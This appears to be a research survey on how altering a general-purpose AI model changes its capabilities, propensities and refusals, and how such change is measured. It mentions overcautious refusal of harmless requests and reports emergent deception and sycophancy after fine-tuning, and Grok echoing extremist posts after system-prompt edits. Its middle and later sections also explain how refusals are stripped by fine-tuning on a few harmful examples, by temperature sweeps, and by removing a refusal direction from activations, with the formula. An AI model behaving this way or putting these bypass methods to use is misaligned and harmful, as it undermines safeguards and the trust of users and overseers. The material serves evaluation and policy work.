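# Which alterations of a general-purpose AI model can substantially change its behaviour and performance

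## What counts as altering a general-purpose model?

A general-purpose AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to do many kinds of task, such as answering questions, translating or writing computer code. Most people who build on such a model alter it. They give it standing instructions, connect it to a search engine, train it further on their own documents, or shrink it to fit a cheaper machine. Some of these alterations transform the model's behaviour and others leave it unchanged. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from the company Meta, on ten harmful examples, after which it refused only 25 to 31 percent of the harmful requests in three standard tests. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, converted several models to a file format about 30 percent smaller, and every output stayed identical,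 bit for bit.

### Weights, training and the origin of refusals

The model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple calculating units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before and passes a result to the next. Every connection between two units has a strength, given by a single number called a weight. The weights and the architecture (the plan of which calculation follows which) together determine how the network responds to an input. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

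Developers train models in two main stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. The first is pretraining, in which a language model learns from a vast body of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Today's leading language models have upwards of a trillion weights and are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is an unreliable assistant.

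Post-training turns a pretrained model into a usable one, with far less data than pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Human judges can score the answers, or an automatic check can, such as one that tests whether a maths answer is right. Distillation uses examples from another, usually stronger, model.

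Developers often use "base model" to mean a model that has only been pretrained. People who study alterations use it to mean whatever model they started from, which has usually already been post-trained. We use the term in this wider sense from here on.

Refusals also come from post-training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The model learns to respond to cues in the wording of those requests, including some that are harmless, so it may refuse an innocent question such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Because a refusal is a learned response to certain patterns of input, further training can remove it or extend it to new patterns. Anyone who has the weights can continue training from where the developer stopped, using the same methods.

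### How few numbers it takes

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory if the model is large. Most people who fine-tune use a method that needs less memory, most commonly low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*.

A network keeps its weights in matrices, which are grids of numbers. In a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning may change all one million entries. LoRA in its smallest form keeps the original grid fixed and trains a separate column and a separate row of 1,000 numbers each. Multiplying the column by the row gives a second grid of the same size, which the software adds to the first. So 2,000 trained numbers adjust a million weights. The possible adjustments are limited, because every row of the added grid is a multiple of the same row. Using more column-and-row pairs loosens this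 restriction. The number of pairs is called the rank, r. For a grid of d rows and k columns, LoRA trains r × (d + k) numbers, while full fine-tuning trains d × k.

Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two of the matrices in each layer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020. That cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, a factor of 10,000. The added grid starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, the user can keep the small file as a separate "adapter" to attach or detach, or add it permanently to the original weights.

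One might expect so small an addition to produce a small effect. Thinking Machines tested this by comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning across a wide range of ranks. On small and medium-sized datasets LoRA generally learned just as well, given a high enough rank. It fell behind when the data outgrew the adapter's capacity, and in some settings also when training took in a large batch of examples before each adjustment of the weights, a gap that a higher rank did not close. In reinforcement learning it kept up even at rank 1, which on Llama-3.1-8B means training about 3 million numbers, or 0.04 percent of the model's size. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning supplies very little information. A run on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each yields roughly one bit per attempt, right or wrong, so 320,000 bits in all, and 3 million numbers have plenty of room for that.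 The ten harmful examples in Asif and Amiri's experiment also went in through LoRA. (Whether computing power, data or cost predict the size of a change any better is a question for later.)

### Three groups of alterations

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to sort alterations by their effect. It addresses when a modified model should count as a new one under the EU's AI Act. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, which published it in October 2025, but the opinions are their own and not the Commission's. They divide alterations as follows.

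- Some changes cannot lead to substantially different behaviour: a different format for storing the model, different chips, or a different way of doing the same arithmetic.
- Other changes act on the system around the model. Better prompts belong here, along with tools, scaffolds (software that gives a model memory and a working procedure) and different ways of choosing among the model's possible outputs. They may improve performance on some tasks, but the model underneath stays as it was.
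- The remaining changes act on the model itself. These are fine-tuning in all its forms, unlearning (training meant to remove particular information), pruning (deleting parts of the network) and quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits).

The claim about harmless changes is close to true by definition, because it covers new chips only if they are introduced "without impacting the output" and new algorithms only "as long as the results are identical". Whoever makes the change must still check that these conditions hold.

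Changes to a model's file format need checking because some alter the model and others that look similar do not. The format that Zhang and colleagues devised meets the condition because it loses no information. Models usually store each weight in 16 bits, eight of which record its rough magnitude. The researchers found that those eight bits carry only about 2.6 bits of information, and that only around 40 of their 256 possible values occur. Their format saves space by giving short codes to the common values, and the software restores the exact original numbers before each calculation. Quantisation also changes how a file stores the weights, but it rounds them, so the original values are lost and the outputs shift at least slightly. It therefore counts as a change to the model itself, as fine-tuning and pruning do.

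Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a chat service can remember facts about a user, and so seem to learn, without any change to the model, because the software only adds those facts to the model's input. Updating the model's weights from user feedback would change the model.

They describe their list as "not exhaustive", and it omits, for example, averaging the weights of two models. They also warn that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, so two alterations of the same kind and similar cost may differ greatly in effect depending on whether they add or remove skills.

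### Where the model ends and the system begins

Sorting alterations this way depends on being able to tell the model from the system around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the usual example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. The distinction is less clear for parts that fall between the two.

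In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 legal, standards and policy documents and found no consistent definitions of the two terms. They propose definitions for neural networks. A model consists of its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects them. To classify a part, they ask whether it is a component of the system and whether it contains trained parameters.

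| Part | Belongs to the model? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Trained numbers |
| LoRA adapter | Yes | Trained numbers, useless without the rest of the model |
| User's prompt | No | Input, not a component |
| System prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) | No | Text, with nothing trained in it |
| Documents fetched from a database | No | Data the model receives while running |
| Temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each token) | No | A setting |
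| Filters on inputs or outputs | Sometimes | Only some filters contain trained numbers |

Filters are hard to classify. A list of banned words contains nothing trained, so it belongs to the system. A filter that is itself a small neural network contains trained numbers, so it qualifies as part of a model. Yet elsewhere in the same paper, Sun and colleagues treat output filters as system components without qualification. Their rule for counting models probably resolves this. Under that rule, trained parts make up one model when they produce a single result together and cannot do so alone. A trained filter can work alone, so it is best understood as a second model inside the same system. Removing it would change what users can get from the product but would not alter the main model.

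Providers often sell a model bundled with filters and a system prompt and call the bundle "the model". Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filtering at the product level, while OpenAI and Anthropic have renamed their equivalent documents "System Cards". Sun and colleagues hold that bundling a model with these components does not alter the model itself.

Hacker and Holweg, in a 2025 proposal that Sun and colleagues discuss, instead sort alterations by how substantial they are. They count retrieval from a database, system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and heavier fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) as substantial. Sun and colleagues object that this only shifts the dispute to what "substantial" means. The objection is fair, but, as they acknowledge, their own definition establishes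 where a change took place, not whether it was big enough to matter. They also leave some cases undecided, such as whether changing a mathematical function inside the network without changing any weights makes a new model.

Where a change took place can still decide who answers for it. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the model. The court looked instead at what they had added, including altered system prompts and the way they had configured the safety constraints, and concluded that they had deliberately drawn the content out. (The legal duties that attach to altered models come later.)

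### Capabilities, propensities and refusals

In the Shanghai case, the defendants were talking about a capability, which is what a model can do when someone makes it try, whereas the court cared about a propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Refusing a request is strictly speaking a propensity too, but it deserves separate treatment because developers train it in deliberately and because it can hide a capability. A model that declines every question about making explosives will score close to zero on a test of explosives knowledge, however much of that knowledge its weights contain. If fine-tuning then raises the score, the most likely explanation is elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already had.

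A model's knowledge and skill can change separately from its refusals because they have different origins. Broad knowledge and skill come mostly from pretraining on trillions of tokens. Refusals come from a much smaller amount of later training and seem to depend on a fairly specific internal structure. Asif and Amiri looked for this structure in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. In the original model, harmful requests shifted the activations in a small set of directions associated with refusing. During training on the ten harmful examples, this shift weakened and the directions themselves changed, in step with the rise in harmful answers. The fine-tuned Llama model could still solve 76 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions, so it had kept much of its maths ability.

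The fact that two things change together proves little about cause, but the paper also tested an intervention. When the same training penalised any change along the refusal directions, the model still refused at least 98 percent of harmful requests, but its maths score was lower, at 67 percent. Refusals and capabilities appear to be largely separable, with some overlap.

It can go the other way too. Heavy pruning might wreck a model's arithmetic and leave its refusals standing, and a new system prompt might make a model flatter its users without adding or removing any skill. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that propensities, and with them risks, can change while capabilities hold still, but the measure they prefer compares capabilities only. (How to measure a change in behaviour is the next question.)

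An alteration therefore needs separate ratings for how likely it is to substantially change a model's capabilities, propensities and refusals. A change is *usual* if most published tests find one. It is *conditional* if it appears only with particular data, settings or targets. For example, *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened refusals in three models, but only when the model had been reluctant enough to answer the examples and had no superficial shortcut for telling them apart. A change is *rare* if it occurs only in isolated cases and because of a fault, such as a bug in the decompression software corrupting weights that should have been restored intact.

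The words describe how often researchers have found a change, not how large or dangerous it was. They also depend on which models researchers have been able to test. Asif and Amiri tested five models with between 2 and 14 billion weights, about a hundredth the size of the leading models or less.

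## How can one tell that a model's behaviour has changed substantially?

The simplest check is to give the original model and the altered one the same test and compare their scores. But equal scores can hide a lot of change. If two models each get 80 of 100 questions right, their results can still differ on up to 40 questions, because each may have missed a different 20. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two more informative comparisons: the models' levels of ability across broad domains, and their answers to individual questions.

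### Comparing levels of ability

A capability profile is a short list of numbers, one for each domain of ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues take their domains from a companion paper, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, which lists four: attention and scanning; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. To produce the numbers, they use a procedure called ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which rates each test question by how much of each ability it demands. A model's level in a domain depends on how often it succeeds at each level of demand.

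Suppose an alteration changes a model's scores in four domains from (4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 4.5) to (4.0, 3.5, 4.2, 4.1). The third score rises by 1.2 and the fourth falls by 0.4. One can summarise the change in a single number by adding the absolute differences, which gives 1.6, or by taking the largest, which is 1.2.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum, because it takes in every domain and because successive changes add up. If the model above had changed in two steps, first the gain and then the loss, the sum would be 1.2 for the first step, 0.4 for the second and 1.6 for the whole. The largest difference would be 1.2 after the first step and still 1.2 after the second, so the loss would leave no trace. A developer could lower one domain after another in this way without the measure ever rising. (The sum adds up neatly only as long as no step undoes an earlier one.)

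The sum treats gains and losses alike. A model that lost 1.6 levels of reasoning would be as far from the original as the one in the example, so a regulator worried about dangerous new skills would need to see the separate differences as well as the total.

### Comparing answers one by one

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced the term "flip" for an answer that changes from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the total score. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of models compressed to save memory, found that the compressed model's accuracy was identical to the original's in 145 of 1,707 comparisons. In half of those 145, more than 7 percent of the answers had flipped, and in the worst case 34 percent had.

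Flips are easy to count, but the count misses changes from one wrong answer to another. It also depends heavily on accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If each is right 50 percent of the time, this happens on only 50 percent of questions. A low number of flips between two very accurate models is therefore weak evidence that they resemble each other.

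Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that deals with both problems. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. For example, suppose two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right and choose the same option on 90 percent of them. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the questions. Both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and in a third of those cases they would pick the same wrong option, which adds 0.013. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.653, and CAPA is (0.900 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and a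 negative score means they agree less often.

This worked example uses only each model's chosen answer. The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. The average of these sums over all questions is the observed agreement. This measure is more sensitive than a comparison of chosen answers, which would count two models as disagreeing if one split its probability 51 to 49 between two options and the other 49 to 51, though they barely differ. Such a comparison would also miss the large difference between a model that gives an answer 99 percent probability and one that gives the same answer 51 percent.

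An exact copy of a model does not always score 1 against the original under the full version of CAPA. For example, if a model gives the right option a probability of 0.8 on every four-option question and splits the rest evenly, its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.8² + 3 × 0.067², or about 0.653. The chance agreement is the same, so CAPA is 0. Only models that put all their probability on one option score 1 against themselves. To interpret an altered model's score fairly, one therefore needs to compare it with the original's score against itself.

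Comparing profiles and comparing answers can also give different results. A model may keep its profile while many of its answers flip, provided it gets as many right as before at each level of difficulty. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a model answers exactly as before up to some level of difficulty and then does far better at the next one, so its capability rises considerably although few of its answers change. They favour profiles for deciding whether an altered model is a new one, because a general-purpose model is by definition competent at a wide range of tasks, and comparing answers across that range would take an impractical number of tests. CAPA is better for finding a narrow change in a domain chosen in advance.

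### What ability tests miss

Both measures use questions with right answers, so they can miss a change in propensities or refusals that does not affect capabilities. Multiple-choice questions about behaviour would be a poor fit for CAPA, because its correction for chance assumes that one option is correct. They would also be a poor fit for refusals, which usually come as a paragraph of text. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave the details to future work.

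*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that propensities, such as caution, need a different kind of scale from abilities. On the usual scales, more of an ability always makes success more likely, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. An overcautious assistant refuses harmless requests, for example, and a reckless one deletes files without asking. The paper therefore models success as likely within an "ideal band" and less likely on either side of it. The researchers shifted the propensities of six model families in both directions and found that estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) provides a general set of scales and test items that different studies can share. The first paper shifted propensities deliberately,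 though, and an unplanned side effect of fine-tuning may be harder to detect.

### Judges that misread fine-tuned models

Refusals and harmful answers are free text, so they have to be read to be classified. One study may produce millions of answers, so researchers usually use another language model to judge them. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, examined how well this works on fine-tuned models. They trained four small models, of 1 to 8 billion weights, on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests from existing safety benchmarks. One judge, Meta's Llama Guard, labelled answers as safe or unsafe, and another, from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, labelled them as refusing or complying.

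Two of the datasets, ARC and BoolQ, teach a model to reply with a single letter or with yes or no. After this training, some models replied to the safety questions in the same way, so a request for dangerous instructions might get only a letter in response. Such a reply helps nobody do harm, but Llama Guard labelled many of them unsafe. It labelled 6.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers harmful before training, 35.8 percent after training on the school science questions in ARC, and 7.0 percent after training on the maths problems in GSM8K. The ARC figure probably overstates the damage to the model's safety training, because much of what the model lost was probably the ability to reply in sentences.

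The two judges' scores also differed for models trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, where incoherent replies were unlikely. Compliance was mostly higher than harmfulness, because a model can engage with a harmful request and still give a safe answer. In the smallest Llama model, compliance often rose during training while harmfulness fell. Whether that model became less safe depends on whether one wants it to refuse harmful requests or only to avoid giving harmful answers.

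Even with a single judge, the choice of questions could reverse the result. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more often on 500 clearly harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the answers (how improbable the text is according to a language model) alongside safety, since a high value suggests that the answers may be gibberish.

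Goel and colleagues also found a bias, across nine judges and 39 models, towards models whose answers resembled the judge's own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51 percent against 41). If fine-tuning makes a model's answers more like the judge's, its marks may rise for that reason alone.

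### Matched controls

A reliable judge can show that a model's behaviour has changed without showing why. A model trained on bad medical advice is also trained on medical questions and on answers of a certain length and format, and any of these could alter its behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) separate these effects in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. As a matched control for each harmful training set, they also train the same model on the same prompts with good answers.

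They did this for eight models and thirteen training sets, and tested the results on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out test items on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice will naturally give more of it. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the harmful sets that had matched controls moved the models by 0.233 on average and the controls moved them by −0.023, so the bad answers caused nearly all of the shift.

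The control for one training set, of insecure computer code, was not a true match because it shared less than 5 percent of that set's prompts. This control shifted the model Ministral-3-14B by 0.275, while no other control in the study produced a shift above 0.090. Training on code of any kind may account for part of the apparent effect of insecure code in that model.

The scale itself needs care. EMERGE divides each increase by the room that was left for one:

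shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

A rise from 60 to 80 percent counts as 0.5, and a rise from 0 to 20 percent as 0.2. This makes shifts look large for behaviours that were already common. The benchmark reports a shift of 0.425 for deception in Gemma-4-31B, which is a rise of about 12 percentage points from a starting rate of 70 percent.

Scoring each behaviour separately reveals changes that a single rate misses. Earlier studies of emergent misalignment mostly asked a few open-ended questions and reported the share of bad answers. The models trained on insecure code gave no bad answers to the standard set of eight questions, yet their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates on those questions, their scores on the behaviour where they differed most were typically 0.28 apart, four times the difference produced by resampling the test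 items.

Domingues and colleagues also measure capability separately, with tests of science knowledge, maths and instruction-following, because a model that loses skill will give more false answers even if it is no less honest. They flag any model that loses more than five percentage points while its misalignment rises. Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest misalignment shift, lost 6.7 points, so lost skill may explain some of that shift. Across all the models, the harmful sets lowered scores by only 1.4 points on average and the controls gained 0.1, a gap too small to explain the difference in behaviour.

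The benchmark still relies on two model judges, which can share the same mistakes. On a scale that, like CAPA, corrects for chance, the judges agreed with each other at 0.80 but with a human annotator at only about 0.60.

### How large is "substantial"?

None of these measures comes with a threshold for substantial change. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the thresholds for their two measures to policymakers, and add that choosing one may require data on how many altered models each possible threshold would flag. Researchers who need a threshold set their own. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) compared 213 publicly shared fine-tuned models with their originals on 1,523 safety prompts. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. They called a model "largely unchanged" in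 a category if its average score moved by less than 0.08, and "substantially" safer or riskier if it moved by 0.60 or more.

The average would shift by 0.60 if 15 percent of the answers went from the bottom of the scale to the top, which most people would probably accept as substantial. Very small changes can reach the lower cut-off. The political persuasion category has 20 prompts, so a single answer that goes from 1 to 3 raises the average by 0.10, enough for the model to count as "slightly riskier".

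An unaltered model may respond differently to the same prompt on two occasions, because of chance in the choice of tokens or small differences in how the software groups its calculations. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision-making model can be compressed, measures this "noise floor" by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and with the inputs in a different order, and counting how many of its decisions change. Changes in a compressed model's decisions are evidence that compression altered its behaviour only if they exceed that number.

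Fine-tuning adds another source of noise, since two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models if they start from different random numbers. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so their margins of error cover the choice of test items but not variation between training runs. Repeating all 104 combinations several times would have taken far more computing power.

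## How much can behaviour change while the weights stay the same?

Companies that run language models constantly move them to newer chips, install faster software or have one server answer more users at once, and they expect the models to behave as before. These changes rarely affect behaviour much unless something breaks. People also deliberately change how a model works by giving it new instructions, more time to think, or tools for taking notes and running programs. None of these changes alters the weights, but new instructions and tools can affect behaviour as much as further training.

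### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer, but often it doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explained why.

Rounding is part of the cause. A computer keeps a limited number of digits of each number, so it rounds the result of each addition, and the size of the error depends on the order of the additions. With room for three digits, adding 4 to 1230 twice leaves 1230, because the computer rounds 1234 back down each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds up to 1240. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to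 zero.

The order of the additions depends on how many other people are using the server, because the server handles many requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each of the chip's processing units can do all the additions for its own share of the work. When the batch is small, this would leave some units idle, so the software splits long sums among several units and then combines the partial totals. The calculations that generate text don't depend on the unpredictable order in which parallel units finish, which many engineers had blamed for the variation. Repeating exactly the same batch on the same chips and software gives identical results.

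These tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and each token influences all the later ones. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the lab used software that always adds in the same order, whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

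Pacchiardi and colleagues give batch size as an example of a change that "cannot" substantially alter behaviour as long as the results are identical. On an ordinary server, however, changing the batch size changes the results, so the claim, taken literally, covers few real changes of hardware or serving software. A more useful test is whether the differences exceed the normal variation between runs of the same model.

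Most of the 80 answers about Feynman would probably serve a reader equally well. Small differences can grow more in longer outputs. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-weight reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers). They kept the temperature at 0 and varied the batch size and the number and type of chips. Accuracy varied by up to 9 percent and the length of answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Such a difference in accuracy could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models. But rounding errors don't favour right or wrong answers, so there is little reason to expect a change of chips to make a model consistently better or worse.

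### When serving software breaks

A fault in the systems that run a model can consistently degrade its answers. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems running Claude.

An error at Anthropic sent some requests for its model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers for reasons the company does not explain. At first the error affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers made it more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages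 tended to go to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

Another fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A reply to an English prompt might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and generated code could contain obvious errors.

The hardest bug to track down was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Before choosing a token, Anthropic's software keeps only the most probable candidates, whose probabilities typically add up to 99 percent or more. It found them with a fast approximate method that should have made mistakes only about the least likely candidates. But with certain batch sizes, the method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug. Engineers removed the workaround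 in late August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem, and after that the same prompt might succeed on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's usual checks, which include benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups of users, did not reveal the problem. The company says this is partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Such a rare fault is also hard to detect in average scores. If it affects 0.8 percent of requests, it can lower an average score by at most 0.8 points, even if it ruins every affected answer, and many benchmarks vary by more than that from run to run. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and plans to run them continuously on the live service.

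Substantial changes from new chips or serving software therefore look rare, and they come from faults. Most of the evidence is about answer quality. Anthropic does not report whether the faults also affected which requests Claude refused.

### The same model from different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can sell access to the model, each running it with its own choice of chips, software and settings. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared a host's answers with those of a reference copy given the same prompts, to test whether they differed more than two sets of reference answers would. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77 percent chance of detecting the alterations they tried. They then tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and eleven gave answers that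 differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

A detectable difference is not necessarily substantial, and the test does not identify its cause. Some of the 11 hosts may have changed the weights, for instance by quantising them to save money. The next section covers such changes.

In 2025 Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, began to publish comparisons of how well its Kimi K2 model made tool calls on different hosts. A tool call is a message in a fixed format that asks outside software to do something, such as run a search. If the format is wrong, the request may fail. Some hosts came close to Moonshot's own service, but on others the model called tools much less often or more of its calls had an invalid format. Invalid tool calls harm an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) far more than slightly different wording harms a chatbot.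 Moonshot has a commercial interest in showing that its own service is the best, but it also released the test so that others could run it.

### A few lines of instructions

The simplest deliberate change is to the system prompt. The software places this text before the user's messages, and the model processes both together. Post-training teaches models to follow such instructions, so a few lines can change the manner of every reply.

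In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI apologised publicly. It blamed an update, live for 16 hours, to the software that feeds the chatbot, and said the underlying language model was not involved. The update had brought old instructions back into use, and xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritise engaging replies over its other values, and so to echo users' extremist posts.

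xAI had an obvious reason to protect its model's reputation. The weights must also have played some part, since the lines xAI quoted contain no reference to Hitler or Jews, and another model might have followed them without praising anyone. Still, the timing and the experiments make the instructions a plausible trigger. This was the second such episode in two months. In May, by xAI's account, an unauthorised edit to the prompt had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts.

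A system prompt can greatly change a model's propensities, but the effect depends on the wording and on the model. Changing the prompt requires no training or access to the weights. A fix is just as quick, because deleting the prompt lines responsible removes their influence on the next reply.

### Sampling and steering

Sampling settings control how the software turns the model's scores for each token into a choice. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

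pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that at T = 1 a model begins a refusal with 90 percent probability and a helpful answer with 10 percent, which is odds of 9 to 1. Changing T leaves the model's scores the same but changes these odds. At T = 2 they fall to 3 to 1, so the helpful answer begins 25 percent of the time. At T = 0.5 they rise to 81 to 1, so the helpful answer begins about 1 percent of the time.

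In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) varied the temperature and similar settings and left out the system prompt. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to more than 95 percent in several open models of the time. They tried many settings for each request and selected the most harmful answer, so the figure overstates the effect of any single setting. But it fairly reflects what a persistent attacker can get, which a safety test that uses one setting and one attempt would miss.

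Repeated attempts can also raise useful performance. If a model solves a problem on 20 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The user still needs a way to recognise the right answer. Running a computer program may be enough to check it, but there may be no reliable check for an essay.

Steering intervenes earlier, in the activations, the network's intermediate numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers that one can treat as a direction, r, scaled to length 1. To suppress refusals, they removed whatever part of each activation a lay along that direction:

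a′ = a − (a · r) r

If an activation a has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction r to be removed is (0, 1), then a · r = 4, and subtracting 4r from a gives a′ = (3, 0). The rest of the activation stays the same. Removing such a direction largely stopped 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion weights, from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless ones.

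Steering of this kind changed refusals in every model the researchers tried, so by 2024 the effect was common among open chat models. It requires access to the activations, so anyone who has downloaded the weights can do it, but a customer who only sends text to a company's server cannot.

### Thinking time, tools and scaffolds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to estimate the size of such improvements. It reviewed five kinds of enhancement: better prompts, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and training data produced by models. It compared enhancements by their estimated "compute-equivalent gain". If a model with a search tool scores as well as a model trained with five times the compute but no search tool, the tool has a gain of 5. Most of the enhancements had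 estimated gains above 5, and some above 20.

These estimates come from other people's published results, on whichever tasks each enhancement was designed to improve. They also include some fine-tuning, for example to teach a model to use a web browser. Since 2023, developers have trained models to reason step by step without a special prompt, so the gain that once came from asking them to do so is already part of the model. But the estimates were large enough to show why counting training compute alone, as some laws do, could miss large improvements.

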